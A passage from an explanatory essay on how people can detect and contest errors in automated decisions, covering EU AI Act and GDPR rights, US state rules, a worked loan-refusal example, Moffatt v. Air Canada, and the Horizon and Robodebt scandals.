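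For some systems, the delay may last beyond the official dates. The rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. An insurer that bought such a system in November 2027 and left its design unchanged might never have to comply with Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030.

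### The argument over Article 4

Article 4 applies to every organisation that provides or professionally uses AI, whatever the risk. Employers must consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the context in which staff will use the system, and the people they will use it on. But under the new text, employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

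An online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the original article required measures to ensure sufficient literacy only "to their best extent".

The European Parliament and Council give three reasons for softening the duty: a strict obligation doesn't suit every kind of organisation, it burdens smaller companies in particular, and employers should make AI literacy a priority regardless of possible sanctions. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a statement from an AI education platform, welcomes the result as pragmatic but stresses that employers still have to act.

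The main objection came in January 2026, before the final wording existed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In a press release about the opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended that organisations keep a duty to ensure literacy, and that any new duty on governments add to it rather than replace it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, they reasoned that encouragement alone would not be enough because literacy helps people understand AI, protect fundamental rights and comply with the law. The final text meets much of this objection by keeping a binding duty on employers and adding one on governments to support them, although employers no longer have a duty to ensure literacy.

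The argument about burdens is convincing for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but much less so for an insurer whose staff refuse claims on an AI's recommendation. Since Article 4 already takes context into account, it could have required little of the bakery and more of the insurer. But the old standard was vague, and an employer could easily have presented course certificates as proof of a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. Neither version requires employers to measure whether their staff catch the AI's errors.

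The softening of Article 4 matters more because the other three articles are not in force until December 2027. Until then, an insurer can meet its duties under the four articles with a general course and never tell its claims handlers which documents the claims tool ignores. The Commission must publish practical examples of complying with Article 4. Many employers will probably copy them, so it would help if the examples included briefs about particular systems and tests with planted errors.

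## What do customers need to be told, and does telling them help?

To challenge an automated decision, a customer needs to know that AI was involved, which data the organisation used, why it made the decision, and how to get the decision reviewed. The data are often the most useful for finding an error, because a loan applicant, for example, knows her income and debts better than the lender does. A notice that says only that AI was involved doesn't help her find an error.

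| What the organisation tells her | What she can do with it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | Ask for more information | Whether anything is wrong |
| Which data it used | Compare them with her own records | Which of them affected the result |
| Why it decided as it did | See which facts to dispute first | Whether those facts are true |
| How to get a review | Ask somebody to change the decision | What to put in the request |

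### One loan refusal, explained in three ways

Suppose a woman who earns €2,500 a month applies for a loan to replace her van. The lender's records show that she pays €1,000 a month on existing debts and missed one payment in the past year. She did miss the payment, but she now pays only €600 a month, because she paid off one loan in March and the bank that made it never reported this.

The lender uses a very simple invented formula and approves applicants who score at least 60:

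score = 100 − (debt payments as a percentage of income) − 10 × (missed payments)

She scores 100 − 40 − 10 = 50 on the lender's records, so the lender refuses her the loan. With the correct debt figure, she would have scored 100 − 24 − 10 = 66 and got it.

The lender could send her a generic notice: "We use automated systems to assess applications and cannot offer you a loan at this time." She would learn that a computer was involved, but nothing about her own case.

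The lender could instead list its main reasons: high debt payments in relation to income and a recent missed payment. If she had never missed a payment, she could dispute the second reason. But she did miss one, and she may well think that €600 out of €2,500 is a lot. Both reasons look right to her, so she probably accepts the refusal. If the lender added the figure of €1,000, she would see the mistake at once.

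A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can provide one without publishing its model. Here the lender might say, "With debt payments of €750 a month or less, you would have been approved." That is correct, because €750 is 30% of her income and 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. She already pays less than €750, so she knows the lender has something wrong, even though it hasn't told her what its records show.

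She can also use a counterfactual of this kind to see whether the error matters. If she really paid €900, the lender's figure would still be wrong, but correcting it would raise her score only to 54. Because €900 is also above the €750 limit, the letter wouldn't prompt her to dispute an error that didn't change the result. However, this kind of counterfactual can miss two smaller errors that change the result only in combination.

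However, most refusals have several counterfactuals. The lender could just as truthfully have written, "With no missed payment in the past year, you would have been approved." She knows she missed a payment, so this sentence would hide the error as effectively as the generic notice. Software that looks for the "smallest" change doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide whether €250 a month is a smaller change than one missed payment.

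| What the lender sends | Does she discover the repaid loan? | Would she discover a missed payment that wasn't hers? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic notice | No | No |
| Main reasons, without figures | Probably not | Yes |
| Counterfactual about her debts | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual about the missed payment | No | Yes |
| Main reasons, with the recorded figures | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the best choice for finding false records, and it is no harder to write than the others. A counterfactual is still worth adding because it tells an applicant whose records are correct what she would have to change. But it doesn't guarantee approval, because the lender may have changed its formula by the time she has paid off her debts.

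None of these letters would show that the formula is bad. Perhaps people with seasonal income miss a payment every winter but nearly always repay in the end. She can't discover that from her own refusal, however well the lender explains it. Somebody would have to compare the results for many applicants. A persuasive letter could even make things worse, given how readily lay people accepted wrong skin diagnoses that came with written explanations.

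### The GDPR and a phone contract for €10 a month

In the EU, the main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to see the personal data an organisation holds about her and, for decisions covered by Article 22, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

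If an employee's signature were enough to escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions, the rule would not cover many loan decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. The court held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

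In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) what counts as "meaningful information" about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her credit as too weak. D&B told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score D&B sent her showed very good credit, contradicting the refusal.

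The Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result in their own case. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of their data the system used. An organisation must explain even a complicated system, but it can't meet this duty by sending a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because few people could use either.

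An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted D&B to disclose much more: the data, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check D&B's account. Most customers would struggle to use such a file, but the expert was trying to solve a real problem, because a company that sends a customer a false score could also send her a false explanation.

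The judgment deals with only part of this problem. It requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the explanation has to be faithful, in the sense used earlier, and not just a plausible story written afterwards. D&B also has to explain any difference between the assessment that led to the refusal and the score it sent to CK. But CK has no simple way to test whether the explanation is faithful, and may need a regulator or court to check.

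The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, a counterfactual could be enough, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court treated her right to check the accuracy of her data as a separate part of Article 15. An applicant should use both rights. In the loan example, the sentence about the missed payment might satisfy the duty to explain, but only a copy of the applicant's data would reveal the repaid loan.

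D&B had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. It also ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally excluded access when access would reveal a trade secret.

CK had been refused a phone contract for €10 a month, and for a long time her rights were of little practical use. She won a final decision in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing it rejected her application, saying D&B had already told her enough, although D&B had provided nothing further. The Court's judgment came more than five years later, and the Austrian court still had to apply it.

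### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for telling people when they are dealing with AI. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reports that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Providers must ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, some AI-written texts on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features.

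According to Paul Weiss, the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines mean that a disclosure buried in terms and conditions or several menus deep is unlikely to be enough, and that long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders.

For the woman with the van, Article 50 would matter only if she applied through a chatbot. The lender's duty to tell her that it used a scoring model to refuse her comes from Article 26, which requires organisations to inform people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the duty starts on 2 December 2027.

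Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human makes with the AI's help. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

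It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments did not rewrite it, and it is outside the chapter on duties for high-risk systems. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese law firm, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for provisions without their own date, which seem to include Article 86. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the high-risk rules for credit scoring don't apply until December 2027. An applicant can reasonably argue that she already has the right, but a lender may disagree.

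Until this is settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. That may also change, because the EU is separately considering amendments to the GDPR.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, whether a person or a model made the decision. Citing "internal standards" or a low score doesn't count as giving a specific reason.

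If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to a free copy from the company that supplied it, and allows her to dispute errors. For the woman with the van, the copy would probably be more useful than the reasons, because it would show the repaid loan as still open. Neither law requires the lender to tell her that AI was involved, give her a counterfactual, or have a person reconsider the decision.

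California has added rules on automated decisions in finance, housing, education, employment and health care. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a business must give Californians a notice before it uses the technology, a chance to opt out (with exceptions), and access to information about how it used the technology. Businesses that already use it for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The notice must explain how the system processes personal information, but according to National Law Review, the final rules no longer require it to describe the system's logic, which a customer has to ask for separately.

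California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), human review counts only if the reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment might well have passed this test, and their patients would then have had no right to a notice under these rules. Many loans may also fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

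### Colorado's law and the lawsuit against it

Colorado's broader test covers important decisions that an AI output "materially influences", even if a person makes them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to give notice before it uses AI in this way, though a prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough. If the result is bad for the customer, the company has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the AI's role in it. The company must also explain how to request more information, including the types and sources of the data.

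The customer can then have false data corrected and ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to override the decision. They must also look at the primary evidence rather than simply accept the system's output. Customers can't demand that opinions, predictions or scores be corrected, so the woman with the van could have the €1,000 corrected, but not the score of 50 that followed from it. To get the loan, she would also have to ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

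Companies need to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Nearly every review costs money, so this limit could have given companies an easy excuse to refuse. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's implementing rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, require a company that refuses a review on these grounds to support its decision with specific evidence. The factors include the possible harm to the customer, the cost of the review, and whether qualified staff are available.

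The rules may also have made the reasons more useful. In August, MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reported that the draft required companies to give the principal reasons for a bad result and treated vague references to "internal policies" as insufficient. Lenders can combine this notice with the one federal credit law requires if the combined notice meets both sets of requirements. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that financial companies complained at an October hearing about duplicate or conflicting duties, while consumer advocates warned against changes that would make refusals harder to understand or data harder to correct.

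Even a company that follows the law may be slow. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the October draft gave companies 45 days to complete a review. If the adopted rules kept that limit, a customer who requested a review the day she received the company's letter could get the result 75 days after the original decision, when somebody else has probably rented the flat or taken the job she had applied for.

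The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it immediately. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law's predecessor, which Colorado has since repealed, and both sides agreed to a court order that also covers the new law. According to Jones Walker, the order means the Attorney General won't investigate or prosecute violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on any xAI request to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, and might not make it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), published on 27 November.

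Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and it gives customers no new right to sue. If a company refuses a customer in January 2027 without the required notice, her right to that notice may never be enforced. The law does not affect her rights under federal credit law and anti-discrimination law.

| | That AI was involved | Which data | Why | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Yes | On request | On request | Yes |
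| US federal law, for refused credit | No | Credit report, on request | Main reasons, sometimes only on request | No, but she can dispute errors in the report |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Before use | Categories in the notice, more on request | On request | Opt-out, or in some cases a human appeal instead |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Before use | Types and sources, on request | The decision and the AI's role in it | If commercially reasonable |

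### Employers under New York City's hiring law

A legal duty to inform people can produce very little information. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as an ordinary job seeker would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

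That is 4.6% and 3.3% of employers, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and it leaves employers to decide whether theirs does, so others may have decided that theirs didn't. Neither a candidate who receives no notice nor any other outsider can tell these cases from a violation.

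Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

California and Colorado share this weakness to some extent, because a company must first decide whether its system "substantially replaces" a human or "materially influences" the result. The October draft of Colorado's rules would have helped by presuming that certain kinds of output influence decisions and requiring the company to prove otherwise.

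### Do people read notices and appeal?

People usually ignore a notice they have to get past to reach what they want. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a social network that didn't exist. 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would have taken about half an hour to read. 98% missed terms-of-service clauses under which they would share data with their employers and give up their first-born child as payment.

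This evidence covers long documents that people see before anything has gone wrong. A customer whose bank has just refused her a loan has much more reason to read a one-page letter. Still, the evidence suggests that the notices California and Colorado require before a decision will help few people directly, and that the information sent after a refusal matters more.

There is better evidence that people who see their own data can find errors that a lender's model cannot detect. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their credit reports with a trained assistant. About a quarter found at least one error that might affect their credit score. About four in five of those who disputed an error got some change to their report, and roughly 5% of all participants ended up in a better credit category. The study is old, and the share of people who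 would find such errors without an assistant is probably lower.

Telling people how to appeal doesn't lead many of them to do it. American health insurers must tell patients why they refused a claim and how to dispute the refusal. Yet KFF, a health policy organisation, found that patients with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that patients appealed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other refusals may have been wrong much less often, but probably more than a tiny share of them were wrong.

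These figures don't show whether better reasons would lead to more appeals, or to better-founded ones. More appeals are not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a generic letter leads 2% of each group to appeal. The lender receives 20 appeals, two of them justified. If adding the recorded data to the letter raised the rate to 30% among the wrongly refused and left it unchanged among the others, the lender would receive 48 appeals, 30 of them justified. But if the new letter merely annoyed people and 5% of each group appealed, the lender would receive 50 appeals, only five of them justified.

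The lender would see about the same number of appeals in both cases. To find out which letter works better, it could send each version to randomly chosen applicants and have experienced staff reassess a sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The number of wrong refusals corrected is a better measure than applicants' satisfaction with the explanation.

### What disclosing AI does to trust

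Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet about AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot or a human made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to skilled salespeople. When the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

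The same chatbot served customers in both conditions, but they considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic once they knew it was a chatbot. People have become much more used to talking to AI since 2019, so the effect may well be smaller today.

The loss of trust that comes with disclosing AI use probably hasn't disappeared. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI for their work. However, trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. A company therefore has a reason to tell its customers first if it expects them to find out, but not if it expects to keep its use of AI hidden, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

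Lower trust doesn't mean customers catch more errors. The woman with the van might trust her lender less after reading that it uses AI, but she would still know nothing about the repaid loan. Disclosure is still worth having because people can't ask for an explanation of an automated decision if they don't know that such a decision was made.

### How much should a customer have to check?

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada arose after he relied on a chatbot's answer without checking it, though he could have. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within 90 days, but Air Canada refused him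 the discount.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline argued that the customer could have found the correct rule by following the chatbot's link. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

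This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. It also depended on what was reasonable in the circumstances, so a customer who relied on an absurd answer, such as a promise of free flights for life, might well lose. Still, the tribunal seems right that the airline should do the checking rather than the customer. Air Canada could have tested its chatbot against its own policy once for all its customers, while each customer would have to check separately, often in a hurry and, in this case, just after a death in the family.

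The link is a good example of transparency that protects the company more than the customer. Moffatt could easily have used it to check the answer, but the chatbot's confident reply gave him no reason to. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment mostly didn't open their sources either.

It is more reasonable to expect a customer to check facts about her own life. The woman with the van knows which loans she has repaid, and the lender could not have discovered through any amount of testing that its record was out of date. But she can check the record only if the lender shows it to her, and she can't be expected to check the lender's formula, error rate or policies. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which many customers would not have. Without it, he might have found it hard to prove what the chatbot had told him.

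## Why do faulty systems keep running after people have noticed?

A faulty system keeps running until somebody with the power to stop it accepts that the fault is real, and that person often works for the organisation that would have to pay for it. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada partly because he had a screenshot, but many other people who were right about a faulty system had no such evidence.

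Public inquiries into Horizon and Robodebt obtained internal records that outsiders rarely see, so they show in unusual detail why faulty systems keep running after people have noticed. Horizon is the British Post Office's accounting software, and Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Horizon mostly did arithmetic, and anyone could work out Robodebt's central calculation on paper. Neither was AI in the modern sense, but most of the reasons people couldn't get them stopped had little to do with the technology.

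### A shortfall in the till

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract to the Post Office. They used to keep their accounts on paper, but from late 1999 the Post Office moved them to Horizon, a computer system supplied by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. A sub-postmaster could count the cash and stock in her branch and compare them with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed £10,000 in cash and she counted £8,000, she had a shortfall of £2,000.

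That count was an independent check on the software. It could show that something was wrong, but not what. A customer might have received too much change, an assistant might have stolen the money, or Horizon might have recorded a transaction that never happened. To tell these apart, she needed to know what the software had done.

Sarah Osolinski, who worked in a branch with regular shortfalls, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that the helpline sometimes helped her. More often, she said, the staff told her to pay the money in, or took her through what sounded like a script until "your problem would double in front of you." She mostly stopped calling about shortfalls, and most weeks she put her own money in.

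In Computer Weekly's *IT worker evidence reveals a toxic Post Office IT helpdesk*, a former helpdesk worker named Singh said that staff had too little training to help, assumed that sub-postmasters were incompetent or dishonest, and preferred to tell them that the problem was theirs. Singh was a student on a 12-month placement, so he saw only part of the operation. But the helpdesk was one of the few places where anyone could have noticed that many branches had the same problem.

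Over 12 weeks in 2004, Lee Castleton's branch accounts showed unexplained losses of about £27,000, and he began phoning other sub-postmasters to ask whether they had similar trouble. He also asked the sub-postmasters' federation for help. According to Computer Weekly, it told him to join first, then returned his membership fee because of the problem he wanted help with. The Post Office spent about £300,000 defeating him in court, and he went bankrupt.

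The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) found that bugs had sometimes made Horizon show losses that weren't real, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that this could happen. Even so, the Post Office maintained what the Inquiry calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate."

According to Computer Weekly, a former director of the supplier told the Inquiry that the problems reported before the launch should have stopped the roll-out, and that people who couldn't balance their books deserved "the benefit of the doubt".

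Even a complete printout of a sub-postmaster's transactions might not have settled her case. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*, some Fujitsu support staff could change branch accounts remotely in ways the sub-postmaster couldn't see, and Fujitsu had no control over their access. If the printout didn't show such a change, she couldn't use it to prove that someone else had altered her accounts.

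She could also lose her case by keeping poor notes. In a document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office described a complaint about conflicting advice from the helpline. The complainant's letter gave no dates or other details that would identify the calls, so the Post Office investigated no further. It could match calls to the staff who had answered them, but only after the complainant identified the calls.

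### The presumption that the computer was right

The law made this imbalance worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected its output, before using that output as evidence. Parliament then repealed the requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up as "the computer is always right".

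In principle, a defendant needs to show only that the software *may* have malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then prove that it didn't. But a sub-postmaster who said that Horizon had recorded a false loss had little evidence except the loss itself, which looked the same as theft. She didn't have the list of known faults, which was the best evidence.

Restoring the old rule might not have protected the defendant, because an organisation that insisted its data was always accurate would probably have found an employee willing to certify that the computer was working. A duty to hand over the record of known faults would have helped her more, because she could have compared it with her own accounts.

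The presumption is hard to reform. The Ministry points out that computer evidence appears in many prosecutions, including routine driving offences, so a demanding test could slow the courts. It suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or fraud alerts, and excluding evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs. BCS, the professional body for computing, told the Ministry that the presumption was increasingly unfit for use. But the judge in the main Horizon case has said there is no simple replacement, Computer Weekly reports.

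The Ministry's proposed scope includes AI, which the presumption fits even less well. Accounting software with a fault isn't working as it should, but a fraud-detection model that is wrong in 6% of cases can be working as its developers built it each time it flags an innocent person. Proof that the computer "was operating correctly" would therefore be weak evidence that the person it flagged had committed fraud. The court would also need to know how often the model is wrong in similar cases.

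### How Robodebt turned irregular work into debt

Robodebt's error was in its method. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the average with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the system could produce a debt.

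Suppose, under simplified, invented rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to a person with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. She then finds a job, stops claiming benefits, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year.

Her income for the year is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore treats her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Earning that much would have reduced each payment by $450 (half of the $900 above the limit), so the system calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing.

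Now suppose a man earned the same $26,000 during his 13 fortnights on benefits and hid all of it.

| | Worked after leaving benefits | Worked secretly while on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $2,000 |
| Assumed earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Actual debt | $0 | $6,500 |
| Debt according to the system | $5,850 | $5,850 |

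The system cannot distinguish the two people because averaging removes the only difference between them, which is when they earned the money. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the assumption of steady income is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. It was especially likely to fail for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

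The woman could check the annual income in her letter against her tax return and find it correct. A correct figure can make a wrong result look sound, just as plausible reasons can in a loan refusal. To find the error, she would have to know how the system used the figure.

Robodebt recipients who found an error still had to disprove the debt, often with bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. This body represents the centres that advise people with such debts, so it is hardly neutral, but its main point is hard to dispute. The department had the power to demand those documents itself but left recipients to find them, so a former café worker might have to track down an employer that closed in 2012.

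There is a reasonable case for asking recipients for payslips, since they know where they worked and a department can't phone every employer. But that doesn't justify treating a missing payslip as proof of a debt. The scheme looked efficient partly because it moved the work of checking from the department to people who were worse at it.

### What happened to the warnings

Officials had good reason to doubt Robodebt before it began. In 2014, advice within the Department of Social Services raised legal problems with the plan. In 2015, the official in charge of "business integrity" at the Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, helped prepare the proposal for Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that he intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers during that work. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt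 rollout* reports that he knew about the 2014 advice at the time.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2017 Whiteford also warned about the scheme's income averaging. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking that officials couldn't possibly have done such a thing.

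The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an investigation into the scheme that year. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that a senior official at the Department of Social Services concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that she, too, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated and didn't find enough admissible evidence for criminal charges.

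Lower-level staff were a weak safeguard because their targets were based on the number of notices they processed. An employee who spent an hour disproving a debt would have fallen behind a colleague who sent the notice.

The government stopped raising Robodebt debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, about three years after public criticism began. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, averaging as the scheme used it produced inaccurate results and broke the law. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commissioner writes that she expected to learn how such an unreliable method had become policy. She was startled by how many other things had gone wrong, including how little interest anyone seemed to have had in whether the scheme was legal.

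The evidence suggests that the people who understood the problem lacked the power to stop the scheme, while some of those with influence over it kept what they knew from others.

### One case out of thousands

A person with one wrong result can't tell whether the system is faulty or she made a mistake. The Horizon software handled about six million transactions a day, according to the *Technical Appendix* to Mr Justice Fraser's judgment (2019). If only one in ten million had produced a false loss, the 12,000 branches would together have had 180 false losses in a year of 300 working days, and the average branch would have had one every 67 years.

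A sub-postmaster in that position would probably never meet anyone with the same problem, and the helpline could truthfully tell her that nearly every transaction was correct. Real faults were less evenly spread, since Castleton had weeks of them, but the example shows how a very reliable system can ruin people who cannot find each other.

The pattern was easier to see from the centre. Mayer Brown (2025) cites a reported figure of more than 900 sub-postmasters convicted on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, or more than 50 a year. The previous 11 years saw 90 convictions, about eight a year, and most of those came after an early version of Horizon was introduced in 1996.

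The sixfold rise in convictions was a good reason to test Horizon before prosecuting anyone else, even though it didn't prove that the system was faulty. New software can also uncover theft that paper accounts had hidden, and a manager who had paid for the software would have found that explanation attractive.

An AI system can make the pattern harder to see from outside. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a customer who tries to demonstrate an error may get a correct answer. Its mistakes may also affect a group that nobody has thought to count, such as applicants with two employers. But many AI products carry a warning that they can make mistakes, so an organisation would find it harder to claim, as the Post Office did, that its system is never wrong.

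### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the person protects the system and the organisation behind it by making them appear sound.

Sub-postmasters fit the description closely. They couldn't inspect or repair Horizon, but they had to cover the losses it showed, and courts convicted hundreds of them. Blaming them also helped keep the system running, because each conviction looked like further evidence that the money really was missing and Horizon's figures were correct.

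Employees who supervise AI could be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching. A caseworker with ninety seconds per file who signs 300 recommendations a day is unlikely to notice a subtle error, but her name will be on the wrong decision. If her employer disciplines her but keeps the quota, the next caseworker will miss the same error.

Elish's idea shouldn't be used to excuse everyone involved, however. The two Australian officials misled people whose job was to scrutinise the scheme, so they weren't taking the blame for a machine they couldn't control. To decide whether blame is fair, it helps to ask what the person knew, what she could have done and how much time she had.

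An organisation can also respond to a warning about its work by treating the person who gave it as the problem. Two recent cases show this, though neither involved automated systems. The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026) reports that, according to a government review, the consulting firm treated a whistleblower's allegations about misused client data mainly as an "employment matter" and paid too little attention to whether they might be true. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined an English hospital where a nurse was later convicted of murdering babies. It found that clinicians who raised concerns were themselves investigated, according to Bond Turner's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026), a summary by lawyers for some of the families.

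### Why people stay silent

People who see this happen to others have a reason to keep quiet. Computer Weekly's *Amnesia hides names of individuals behind Post Office's head on a spike* reports that Castleton's barrister says the Post Office put Castleton's "head on a spike" to deter other sub-postmasters. That is his own side's interpretation, but it would explain why the Post Office spent about 11 times the disputed sum on one case. If Castleton had won, every other sub-postmaster with a shortfall could have used the same argument.

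Osolinski, by contrast, stopped calling because calling didn't help. A promise that the Post Office would never punish anyone for reporting a shortfall would not have changed that, but one competent answer might have.

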